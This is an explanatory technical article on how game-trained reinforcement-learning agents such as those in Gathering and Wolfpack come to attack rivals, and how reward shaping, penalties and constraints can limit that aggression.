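# Supervising what an AI learns in a virtual environment: constraining aggressive strategies in game-trained agents

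## How agents learn in game worlds, and what aggression means there

Researchers have long used games to train and test artificial intelligence, because a game supplies a world, a set of legal moves and a score. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, a program plays many times and adjusts its play to raise its score. Such programs sometimes learn to attack, block or deceive other players, although nobody asked them to. Developers who want a capable player without that behaviour need to know how it develops.

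*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two programs collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns its picker 1 point, and apples grow back some time after they are picked. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a set time. A hit does not change either player's score. In some versions of the game, the players still learned to shoot often, because a player whose rival is gone has the apples to itself.

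### The training loop

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook reduces reinforcement learning to three signals that pass between an agent (the program that learns) and its environment (everything the agent cannot change at will). At each time step, the agent observes all or part of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. In Gathering, the observation is a coloured picture of 16 by 21 squares ahead of and beside the player. There are eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. The reward is 1 for picking an apple and 0 otherwise.

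An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. In a very simple world, a table could hold the policy, but most current systems use a neural network. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) describes the typical arrangement, in which the network turns a representation of the state into probabilities for the possible actions, and training changes the network's weights. Programmers don't write a line of code telling the agent to fire when a rival comes near, so they can't remove that behavior by deleting one.

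An agent that went only by the next reward would have no reason to fire, since firing earns nothing. But training aims at the return, which is the total of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward matters, and near 1 a distant reward counts for almost as much as a near one. Some invented numbers show how much can hang on it. Suppose that two players who share the apples get half an apple per step each, and that a player who spends two steps firing then has ten steps alone at one apple per step. Over the twelve steps, sharing brings 6 apples and shooting brings 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in Gathering, the two returns come to about 5.7 and 9.4, and shooting still pays. With a discount factor of 0.5 they come to about 1.0 and 0.5, and it does not. The break-even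 point is near 0.71. (All this leaves out a rival who shoots back.)

How does training raise the return? Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into families. Policy-based methods change the policy network directly, so that actions which led to higher returns become more likely. Value-based methods, which the Gathering agents used, estimate the return that will follow each action and then mostly take the action with the highest estimate. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in state s, then each remembered step of play moves it a little:

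Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available there, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and one based on the latest experience.

The Gathering agents first shoot by chance. They act entirely at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions then falls gradually to one in ten. Occasionally two random shots hit the rival, it disappears, and the agent collects more apples. The update raises the estimates for the actions just before those apples, and over many repetitions the max term carries the increase back to the shots themselves. The agent then fires on purpose, but only in the sense that firing now has its highest estimate.

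Wong and colleagues describe a moving-target problem that arises when several agents learn at once, because the best policy for one agent changes whenever the others' policies change. The Gathering agents don't account for this. Each treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about what the other is learning. The update rule therefore handles a rival like any other moving part of the environment and applies no penalty for removing it.

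### Opponents and partners

A competitive agent needs an opponent to practise against, and the easiest one to obtain is the agent itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The method needs no human players, and the opponent improves as the agent does.

Self-play's known weakness is forgetting. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on drones that learn to catch a target with a net, notes that plain self-play overfits to a single opponent and loses the ability to beat earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this can happen. An agent that always plays rock is replaced by one that always plays paper, which is then replaced by one that always plays scissors. Each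 new version beats the one before it, but the scissors player loses to the original rock player.

The common remedy is to train the agent against a pool of past opponents. OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team battle game Dota 2 without any data from human play, spent 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that has to defeat only its immediate predecessor can succeed with a narrow set of strategies, and playing older versions guards against this. The drone paper describes a refinement that favors past opponents the agent finds harder to beat, so that it spends less time on lopsided games.

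Zhang and colleagues fit such methods into one general scheme. Developers keep a population of policies, train a new policy against opponents from it, add the new policy to the population, measure how the policies perform, and then update the probability of meeting each one. Agents in a population can differ in their rewards as well as their skill. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg (2018) trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena, and each agent learned its own internal reward to complement the rare and late reward for winning. These agents exceeded the win rate of strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. Because developers don't write the whole reward themselves in a system like this, it is harder to predict what an agent will pursue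 on the way to winning.

All of these schemes aim to make the agent strong and robust. A pool of the agent's past versions may contain many styles of play, but if they all learned from the same competitive reward, the agent gets little practice with a partner who prefers to share, or with a person who leaves when the game turns unpleasant.

### Which attacks are unwanted

A workable definition of aggression in trained agents is an action that lowers another agent's return or removes it from play. This definition is based on effects, so it requires no claim about anger or malice. Such a claim would be hard to support for the Gathering agents, whose default networks have only two hidden layers of 32 units each.

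Defining aggression as any action that lowers another player's return is also very broad. When apples are scarce, picking one lowers the other player's return, and in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every good move does the same. Experimenters therefore count something narrower. Leibo and colleagues count how often an agent fires its beam and divide by the time during which both players were in the game. The count includes misses, so it measures attempts rather than damage. The researchers class a policy as cooperative if its rate is below one threshold and as defecting if its rate is above another, so a policy in between may be neither.

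Aggression is unwanted if the game's designers would have ruled it out had someone asked them, which depends on the game's purpose as well as its rules. Counting attacks is therefore not enough to determine whether they are unwanted.

In many games, agents have to be aggressive to succeed. Dota 2 agents have to fight, poker programs have to bluff, and some drones have to catch a target with a net. Developers have no reason to train agents not to do these things, although they may worry that the same skills could be used in other settings.

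Attacks that the rules allow but the designers did not want are harder to deal with. A racing agent might shove a rival off the track because the game doesn't penalize it. The agent has broken no written rule, and the simulator has worked as its builders intended. Gathering is more a model of this situation than an instance of it, since the researchers included the beam to see when agents would use it.

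Exploiting a bug in the simulator is a separate problem, because developers can fix the bug and retrain the agent. Suppose a bug in Gathering permanently removed a player if the second hit came while the player stood against a wall. An agent that discovered this would have an incentive to drive its rival towards walls. The racing agent isn't exploiting a bug, so developers have to change what it learns or what it may do.

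### Why a score is a narrow objective

The textbook chapter advises that reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In chess, for example, a designer should reward only winning, because an agent that also earned points for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and still lose the game.

This is good advice for chess, where any legal way of winning will do. In a world with more in it, following the advice has a drawback, because a score rewards one achievement and puts no value on anything else. A Gathering agent's reward doesn't include its rival's apples, so even a slight gain for the agent outweighs any loss to the rival.

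One could answer that the designers also want the agent to "leave the other player in the game", so this belongs in the reward. I think that answer is right but incomplete.

The answer is correct but incomplete. The same chapter takes this approach with a robot that collects empty cans. The robot earns +1 per can, and the designer might add negative rewards for bumping into things or being yelled at. But the designer has to anticipate each such event and decide how large its penalty should be. The list of things to leave alone has no natural end, and a badly chosen penalty recreates the problem of the chess player that hoards captured pieces.

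Competitive objectives make the problem worse. If the reward is victory or the difference between two scores, harming the rival earns reward directly. In Gathering, it helps only indirectly, by leaving more apples for the attacker. Leibo and colleagues class Gathering, under many of its settings, as a sequential social dilemma, a game over many steps in which each player has reason to exploit the other or to fear exploitation, although both do worse if both attack than if both hold back.

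### Six places to intervene

Developers who want to curb aggression can do so at six points.

- They can change the reward by adding terms to it, which researchers call reward shaping. In Gathering they could deduct points for every hit on the other player.
- They can impose a constraint, a limit on a separately counted cost that training must respect while it raises the return. A racing agent might have an allowance of one collision per race, however much time a second one would save.
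- They can choose the training partners. OpenAI Five's games against its past versions are a choice of this kind, though one that its developers made for the sake of robustness and not of restraint.
- They can change the world, or train in a whole set of worlds. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grow back, and with it how much an agent stands to gain from being alone.
- They can put a filter on actions, which lowers the score of a harmful action or blocks it at the moment of choice. A filter in Gathering could disable the beam whenever the other player stands in its path.
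- They can choose which trained agent to release. Out of ten racing agents with similar lap times, a studio could pick the one that collides least.

These measures fail in different ways. A penalty can fail if an attack gains the agent more than the penalty takes away. In the invented example above, without discounting, shooting brings 4 apples more than sharing, so the agent still gains by attacking under a total penalty of 3 points but not under a penalty of 5. If the apples then grow back at a different rate, that difference changes and the old penalty may no longer be enough. A constraint doesn't require developers to set a penalty, but somebody must still define and count the harm. A filter leaves the policy unchanged, so the tendency to attack remains in the weights and shows wherever the filter fails to recognise an attack. Selection can only choose among the agents that training produced,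 using only the tests that the developers ran. Developers can also limit whom an agent meets while they are still learning about it. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's research programme in the space game EVE Online begins in an offline copy of the game, away from live players.

### Theory, experiments and case reports

Different kinds of evidence about these measures answer different questions. Theory takes the rules and rewards as given and works out which policy is best. It can show that attacking increases an agent's reward, but not whether a particular agent will learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues make this distinction when they write that most earlier work on such games addressed the question "what should each agent do?", whereas they wanted to know what social effects emerge when each agent follows a particular learning rule.

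The policy an agent learns can differ from the one that would earn it the most reward, for ordinary reasons. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues list the conditions under which the basic form of value-based learning provably arrives at the best policy. The states and actions must be finite in number, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and there must be only one agent, in an environment that does not change. A game with several learners and neural networks does not meet these conditions, so the guarantee does not apply. Some policies are also harder to learn than others. An agent can pick apples while nearly ignoring its rival, but to shoot it has to aim at a moving target, so it may fail to learn an attack that would have increased its reward.

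Controlled experiments show what agents actually learn. The experimenter changes one thing, such as the supply of apples, retrains the agents from scratch and compares the results. If the results differ, the change is probably the cause. The finding is established only for the game, learning method and network size tested, and only further tests can show how widely it holds.

Case reports describe one system in one setting, often a setting too detailed to run many times in an experiment. They can prove that something is possible, but they are weak evidence of what caused it. If a developer changes the reward, the opponents and the training worlds at once, and the new agent then races cleanly against people, the result alone cannot show which of the changes was responsible.

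## Theory: when attacking a rival is the best policy

Anyone who knows a game's rules and rewards can work out whether an attack increases the attacker's total reward. In an invented game simpler than Gathering, for example, two agents share a field where apples appear at a rate of *a* per step. Each agent can pick at most one apple per step, and unpicked apples vanish. While both agents are in the game, they share the apples equally. Either can attack the other, but it must first aim for 5 steps, during which it picks nothing and its rival picks freely. The hit then removes the rival for 25 steps, so the whole attack takes 30 steps.

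Suppose apples are scarce, with *a* = 0.5. An agent that shares gets 0.25 apples per step, or 7.5 over the 30 steps. An attacker gets nothing for 5 steps and then 0.5 apples per step for 25 steps, for a total of 12.5, which is 5 more than it would get by sharing.

With *a* = 2, an agent can share and still pick one apple per step, the most it can, so it ends with 30. An attacker ends with 25 because it loses the 5 apples it could have picked while aiming and gains nothing from the rival's absence.

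However, more apples do not always make an attack less attractive. When the supply is at most one apple per step, a lone agent can pick everything, and the gain from attacking is 25*a* − 15*a* = 10*a*, which rises with the supply to 10 apples at *a* = 1. Above that supply, the gain shrinks, reaching zero at about 1.67 apples per step. A developer who adds a few apples to reduce aggression could therefore make attacking more profitable.

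All of this assumes that an agent's reward is its own score. If the reward is the difference between the two scores, sharing earns nothing, because the scores are equal. In the scarce world, an attacker ends with 12.5 apples and its rival with the 2.5 it picked while the attacker was aiming, a difference of 10. In the plentiful world, they end with 25 and 5, a difference of 20.

| Over 30 steps | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 2 |
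|---|---|---|
| Each agent's score if both share | 7.5 | 30 |
| Attacker's score | 12.5 | 25 |
| Score of the agent under attack | 2.5 | 5 |
| Gain from attacking, if the reward is own score | +5 | −5 |
| Gain from attacking, if the reward is the score difference | +10 | +20 |

A competitive objective thus makes attacking the better policy even where there is plenty for everyone. In the plentiful world, the attacker gives up 5 apples and its rival loses 25, so the score difference moves 20 apples in the attacker's favor.

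### Far-sighted agents

The discount factor γ matters here too, because an attack brings its benefits late. In the scarce world, with own score as the reward, the returns over 30 steps are:

Sharing: 0.25 × (1 − γ³⁰) / (1 − γ)

Attacking: 0.5 × (γ⁵ − γ³⁰) / (1 − γ)

Attacking has the higher return when 2γ⁵ > 1 + γ³⁰, which holds for discount factors (γ) between about 0.87 and 1. At γ = 0.99, sharing returns 6.5 and attacking returns 10.6. At γ = 0.8, sharing returns 1.2 and attacking returns 0.8, so the agent does better to keep picking.

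More far-sighted agents can therefore be more aggressive. In the plentiful world, an agent rewarded only for its own apples never gains by attacking, whatever its discount factor, because sharing already gives it the maximum reward at every step. If the reward is the score difference, the break-even discount factor is again 0.87, regardless of the apple supply.

Developers could in principle prevent the attack by training the agent with a low discount factor, but the agent would then also neglect harmless plans whose benefits come late. The calculation stops when the rival returns. In a longer game, the rival might shoot back, and a far-sighted agent would count that loss too, so a higher discount factor need not always make attacking more attractive.

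### Greed and fear

So far the rival has been passive. When both agents can attack, game theorists describe the situation with four payoffs. R is what each agent gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when these payoffs satisfy the following conditions:

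- R > P, so both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being the only one to cooperate.
- 2R > T + S, so the two cannot do as well by taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

The last condition contains the two reasons to defect. When T > R, the reason is greed, since an agent gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. When P > S, the reason is fear, since an agent that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too.

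The only payoff still missing for the apple world is P. Suppose that when both agents aim, each is equally likely to hit first, and the winner has the field to itself for 25 steps. Each agent's average payoff, P, is then half of what a lone picker collects in that time.

| Supply | R (both share) | T (attacks a sharer) | S (shares under attack) | P (both attack) | Reasons to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
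| *a* = 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | greed and fear |
| *a* = 1.2 | 18 | 25 | 5 | 12.5 | greed and fear |
| *a* = 2 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 12.5 | fear only |

At a supply of 1.2, all the conditions hold and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which greed and fear both favour defection. Whatever the rival does, an agent scores more by attacking. If both attack, each gets 12.5 apples, compared with 18 if neither does. Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs of Gathering from games between trained agents, and most of the dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

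The scarce world falls just short of the definition because 2R and T + S both equal 15. The rival picks every apple that the attacker leaves while aiming, so a one-sided attack moves apples from one agent to the other without wasting any. The temptation to attack is still the same as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a mutual attack still wastes apples.

With two apples per step, greed disappears but fear remains, a pattern that game theorists call a Stag Hunt. Each agent does best by matching its rival's policy, whether that is peace or attack. Mutual peace and mutual attack are therefore both Nash equilibria, which means that neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy. If the rival attacks with probability q, staying peaceful brings 30 − 25q apples on average and attacking brings 25 − 12.5q. Peace is fragile, because an agent does better to attack if it thinks the chance of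 being attacked is above 40%.

Two agents that learn side by side may well settle on the worse equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, discusses how noisy independent learners tend to select the "risk-dominant" equilibrium over the one with the highest payoffs. In a two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff for an agent that thinks its rival is equally likely to attack or share. Here that choice is attacking, which yields 18.75 apples on average, compared with 17.5 for sharing. The result depends on the assumption about mutual attacks. If these removed both agents for 25 steps, P would be 0, which is less than S, and neither agent would have reason to attack out of fear.

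The same two motives appear in larger groups. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test games, defines fear as defectors earning more than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed as defectors earning more when many do. The distinction matters for remedies because an agent that attacks out of greed would attack even a partner it could trust completely.

### Rewards that guide learning without changing the goal

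Developers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, but these can have unintended effects. Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal.

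Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified additions that avoid this problem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that moves to a state of higher potential earns something extra, and it pays the extra back if it returns. Ng and colleagues proved that an addition of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof rests on cancellation. Over a whole game the discounted additions sum to

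[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

This helps a developer who likes the best policy and wants the agent to find it sooner, but not one who wants to get rid of that policy. Suppose that, in the scarce apple world, the designer assigns a potential of 6 to states with both agents in the game and 0 to states with the rival out. Leaving discounting aside, the attacker loses 6 points when it hits the rival but gets them back when the rival returns 25 steps later, so the attack still gains it 5 apples. Attackers are not put at a disadvantage if the game ends before the rival returns, because the theorem requires every final state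 to have a potential of 0. An agent whose rival is still in play therefore loses the same 6 points at the end.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with such additions makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates already include the potentials. Shaping of this kind is therefore equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates. It might delay the agent's discovery that shooting brings more reward, perhaps beyond the end of a short training run, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will never discover this.

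Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the theorem also holds when several agents learn, with Nash equilibria in place of best policies. Every equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of the shaped game, and vice versa. They also proved that adding a reward of any other form can change the equilibria in some games.

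Devlin and Kudenko point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping can improve the joint policy that several agents finally learn, although it leaves the equilibria unchanged. In the plentiful apple world, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, so well-chosen potentials might lead the agents to peace. At a supply of 1.2, and in a single round of 30 steps, mutual attack is the only equilibrium, so shaping has no better one to steer them towards.

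### Fixed penalties

To change the best policy, the designer has to leave out the refund. A fixed penalty of 6 points per hit makes the attack in the scarce world a net loss, since it gains 5 apples but loses 6 points. Collision penalties in racing games work the same way.

If a hit removes the rival for 50 steps instead of 25, however, the attack takes 55 steps in all. In that time the agent collects 13.75 apples by sharing and 25 by attacking, a gain of 11.25, so it attacks despite the 6-point penalty. The agent also attacks if the removal time stays at 25 steps and the supply rises from 0.5 to 1, because the gain then rises to 10. The penalty is also too small if the reward is the score difference, because an attack is then worth 10 points in the scarce world and 20 in the plentiful one.

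A penalty high enough to outweigh any gain from attacking works if the agent can avoid hits entirely, but if it can't, the penalty may also deter it from picking apples. Suppose an agent picking apples near its rival causes an accidental hit once in 100 steps. With a penalty of 100 points, it loses an average of one point per step to accidents and gains only 0.25 from apples in the scarce world. Its best policy is then to stay away from the apples.

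*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar difficulty in a task with no rival. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot learned to run but incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have had to find a workable value in that narrow range, presumably by trial and error.

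### Constraints and the price of a hit

Designers usually find it easier to state how much harm they will tolerate than what each harm should cost, and a constraint lets them do so. Researchers write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected return, J_C(π) is its expected total cost (with later costs usually counting for less), and d is the limit. In the apple world, each hit could have a cost of 1, and the limit could be an average of 0.1 hits per 30-step round. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

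The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty whose size adjusts itself. The agent learns to maximise J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the price of one unit of cost. After each round of learning, the training program also updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below, and α sets how quickly it moves.

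In the scarce apple world, suppose that α is 1, that λ starts at 0 and that the agent always adopts the best policy for the current λ. At first it attacks in every round. Its cost of 1 exceeds the limit by 0.9, so λ rises by 0.9 per update. After six updates λ reaches 5.4, which is more than the 5 apples an attack gains, so the agent stops attacking. λ then falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 5, when the agent attacks again and λ rises to 5.8. From then on the agent attacks once every ten updates, an average of exactly 0.1 hits per round.

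Nobody had to work out the gain from an attack in advance, because training adjusted the penalty to match it. If a hit removes the rival for 50 steps, the adjustable penalty rises to about 11.25, whereas the fixed penalty of 6 would have failed. However, the penalty adjusts only during training. If the game changes after the agent's release, its policy still reflects the old game, and the limit may no longer hold.

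The example also shows a weakness of the method. The agent respects the limit on average while swinging between too many hits and none. *TRIDENT* (2026), a paper on safe learning for several agents, criticizes multiplier methods for this weakness, since the policy can take unsafe actions while the multiplier oscillates. This matters more when the agent trains in a game with live players than in an offline simulation, because violations affect those players even if later training corrects the agent's behavior.

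### Keeping to the limit during training

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to keep to the limit, at least approximately, at every update, not just at the end of training. The method considers only policies close to the current one. It predicts their return and cost from recent play, then chooses the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. It computes the multiplier afresh at each update instead of adjusting the previous one. If the current policy exceeds the limit and no nearby policy is within it, the next update aims only to reduce cost.

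The accompanying theorem bounds how far a new policy can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, δ is the largest permitted distance between the old and new policies, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices could change the expected cost in any one state. The guarantee is much looser than it sounds. With illustrative values of 0.99 for the discount factor, 0.01 for δ and 0.1 for ε, it allows the cost to exceed a limit of 0.1 hits by about 140 hits, which is no protection.

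In the experiments, the method did far better than its bound guaranteed. Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated bodies (a point, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid) to run in circles without leaving a safe zone. They also trained the point and the four-legged robot to gather apples while avoiding bombs. Costs settled close to the limit in all of these tasks. A multiplier method usually ended within the limit too, but sometimes exceeded it during training. With the multiplier method, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

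Something similar could happen with aggression. An agent that can't yet aim lands no hits, so the penalty for a hit stays at or near zero. When the agent learns to aim, little or nothing deters it from hitting until the penalty has risen. But none of these experiments included a rival, so they are evidence about how the method controls a penalized behavior, not about attacks.

### Defining and averaging harm

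If designers count only hits, an agent in the apple world could stand in the only gateway to the field and keep its rival out for 25 steps. It would gain as much as from a shot, without adding to the count. The designers could count the rival's lost apples instead, but they would then have to specify how many apples the rival should have had. When apples are scarce, even ordinary picking would use up part of the limit.

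Averages cause a separate problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard formulation bounds the total cost of a course of play and doesn't guarantee safety in each state. The average can also hide how harm is distributed between games. Suppose the cost is the number of steps for which a rival is out of the game, and the limit is an average of 2.5 per round. An agent could stay within that limit by removing a rival for 25 steps in one round out of ten, or for 2,500 steps in one round out of a thousand, which would probably end the game for that player.

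The same paper mentions two established ways to handle extreme cases. A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds some value. Conditional value at risk is the average cost over a chosen share of cases, such as the worst 1%. Over the worst 1% of rounds, the agent with the occasional short removals averages 25 steps and the one with the rare long removal averages 250, so a limit of 25 on this measure would rule out only the second. But developers have to run many thousands of rounds to estimate the frequency of something that happens about once in a thousand, and those rounds have to resemble the ones in which the harm would occur.

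If a limit is above zero, the agent also tends to use what it allows. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports tests on simulated robots that had to stay below a speed threshold, with separate agents controlling different joints. On two versions of a four-legged robot, the average cost was zero early in training, then grew as the agents used the allowance to gain more reward. On one of these, it exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps of experience, then fell back below it. In the apple world, an agent allowed 0.1 hits per round likewise has a strong incentive to use that allowance.

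### When the others learn too

The theory behind constrained policy optimisation covers a single learner, so its guarantees weaken when opponents are also learning (the moving-target problem). Garrido-Merchán stresses that treating opponents as part of the environment is exact while their policies are frozen but fails once they learn too.

Suppose the rival in the apple world has become good at dodging, so that only one attack in ten hits. An agent that attacks every round then causes 0.1 hits per round, which is the most its limit allows. If the rival later learns to spend more time picking and less time dodging, the same attacks might hit every time. The agent would then cause ten times the permitted harm without changing its policy.

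*TRIDENT* reduces this problem by updating the agents one at a time in a fixed order, so that each update accounts for the new policies of the agents before it. This helps only if one developer controls the training of all the agents. The developer of a racing agent that will meet human players can't control when those players change their strategies.

*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) identifies two further difficulties with larger groups: the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents must optimise a common goal while each respects its own limits. With the eight actions of Gathering, two agents have 64 joint actions per step and ten agents have more than a billion. No training run can try more than a small fraction of these, let alone try them all in every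 state.

Recent results suggest that existing methods still struggle when several agents are learning. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) compares four of these methods on a simulated transport task with one obstacle and a shared cost limit. Its results are averages over six training runs.

| Method | Kept within the limit | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10.4% | 75.7% | 8.8% |
| Constrained policy optimisation for several agents | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
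| Lagrange multiplier for several agents | 33.4% | 33.9% | 7.0% |
| The paper's own method | 82.0% | 42.2% | 35.6% |

The descendant of constrained policy optimisation kept to the limit no more often than the method with no constraint, and it never reached the goal. It may have needed longer training. The paper's own method did much better, though it reached the goal far less often than unconstrained training did, and its practical implementation lacks the guarantees of constrained policy optimisation. The comparison comes from that method's developers, so independent replication would be useful. The agents in this task were partners, as were those that controlled the robot's joints, so neither test shows how well a constraint holds when breaking it would help an agent beat a rival.

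In competition, the effect of a constraint also depends on which agents it binds. At a supply of 0.5, two unconstrained agents that attack each other end with 6.25 apples each on average. A ban on hits raises each score to 7.5 if it binds both agents, but if it binds only one and the rival keeps attacking, the constrained agent's score falls to 2.5. A developer who expects unconstrained opponents may therefore want to permit self-defence, which requires a cost function that distinguishes hitting back from attacking first.

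## Controlled experiments: what makes agents aggressive

To see when agents learn to attack, Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of them in many versions of Gathering and counted how often they fired. The versions differed in how long an apple took to grow back and in how long a player stayed out of the game after two hits. Every version gave one point per apple and nothing for a hit.

Training lasted 40 million steps, or about 40,000 games of 1,000 steps each. Each agent estimated values with its own neural network, called a deep Q-network, and learned only from its own experience.

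Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose, so developers shouldn't expect more training to stop a half-trained agent from firing.

The results broadly agree with the theory, even though the gain from an attack in the invented apple world at first grew with the supply of apples. An agent that faces no penalty needs only a positive gain to learn to attack, and the gain disappeared once apples were plentiful.

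The measure, shots divided by the time both players were in the game, may exaggerate the effect of long removals. If an agent also fires while its rival is away, the measure includes those shots but not that time, so longer absences could raise the rate even if the agent's habits stayed the same. I doubt this accounts for the whole effect, since theory also predicts it, but a count of hits would have been a useful check.

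The researchers also varied the agents' discount factor, which sets how much they value future rewards. Agents with a higher discount factor learned to shoot more readily, as the theory predicts. But where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even far-sighted agents did not learn to shoot.

### Wolfpack

Shooting, the selfish policy in Gathering, takes some skill. In the second game, Wolfpack, the selfish policy is easier than the cooperative one. Two agents, the wolves, chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. In the game's story, this is because two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one can.

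Wolfpack helps to explain the results from Gathering, but it does not test aggression, because a wolf that hunts alone leaves its partner out without attacking it.

Wolves hunted together more often when the reward for a joint capture was higher. In some cases they learned to meet first and then go after the prey, and in others one wolf learned to find the prey and wait for its partner. A larger capture radius also increased the number of wolves per capture, but some of that increase may be automatic, because a larger circle is more likely to contain the second wolf by chance.

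| Change | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Apples grow back faster | Less shooting | – |
| Hits remove a player for longer | More shooting | – |
| Joint captures earn more | – | Fewer lone captures |
| Capture radius is larger | – | Fewer lone captures |
| Discount factor is higher | More shooting | More lone captures |
| Agents learn from a larger store of past steps | Less shooting | Fewer lone captures |
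| Networks are larger | More shooting | Fewer lone captures |

The effect of the discount factor in Wolfpack is harder to explain than in Gathering, since waiting for a partner also means giving up reward now for more reward later. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store of past steps gives an agent more experience of the other player. In Gathering, this experience helps the agent dodge more than it helps it aim, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves coordinate.

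### Why larger networks went both ways

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other (last row of the table), so the effect of network size depended on the game.

Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of each policy. In Gathering, shooting is harder to learn than picking apples because it requires aim. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone because it requires attention to the partner. In both games, the larger network was better at learning the more complicated policy.

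This explanation fits both results, but the researchers offered it after seeing them. A direct test would change the difficulty and keep the payoffs the same, for example by widening the beam in Gathering so that a shot needs little aim. If the explanation is correct, small networks should then shoot about as often as large ones.

If this holds, developers should be careful about what they conclude from a small prototype. The prototype may leave its rivals alone only because it can't learn to hit them. A larger network trained on the same reward in the same world could then turn out aggressive, even though developers had changed nothing that seemed relevant to aggression.

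### Payoff tables from trained policies

In the invented apple world, the four payoffs of the social dilemma followed from the rules. Gathering is too complicated for that, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them from play:

1. They trained some agents in worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and labelled the resulting policies cooperative. They trained others in worlds with scarce apples and long removals, and labelled those policies defecting.
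2. They chose one combination of apple supply and removal time, drew policies from the two groups and had them play each other for one game.
3. They entered the scores in a table with four cells, one for each pairing of a cooperative or defecting policy with another.
4. They repeated the games until the averages in the cells settled, and then did the same for the other combinations.

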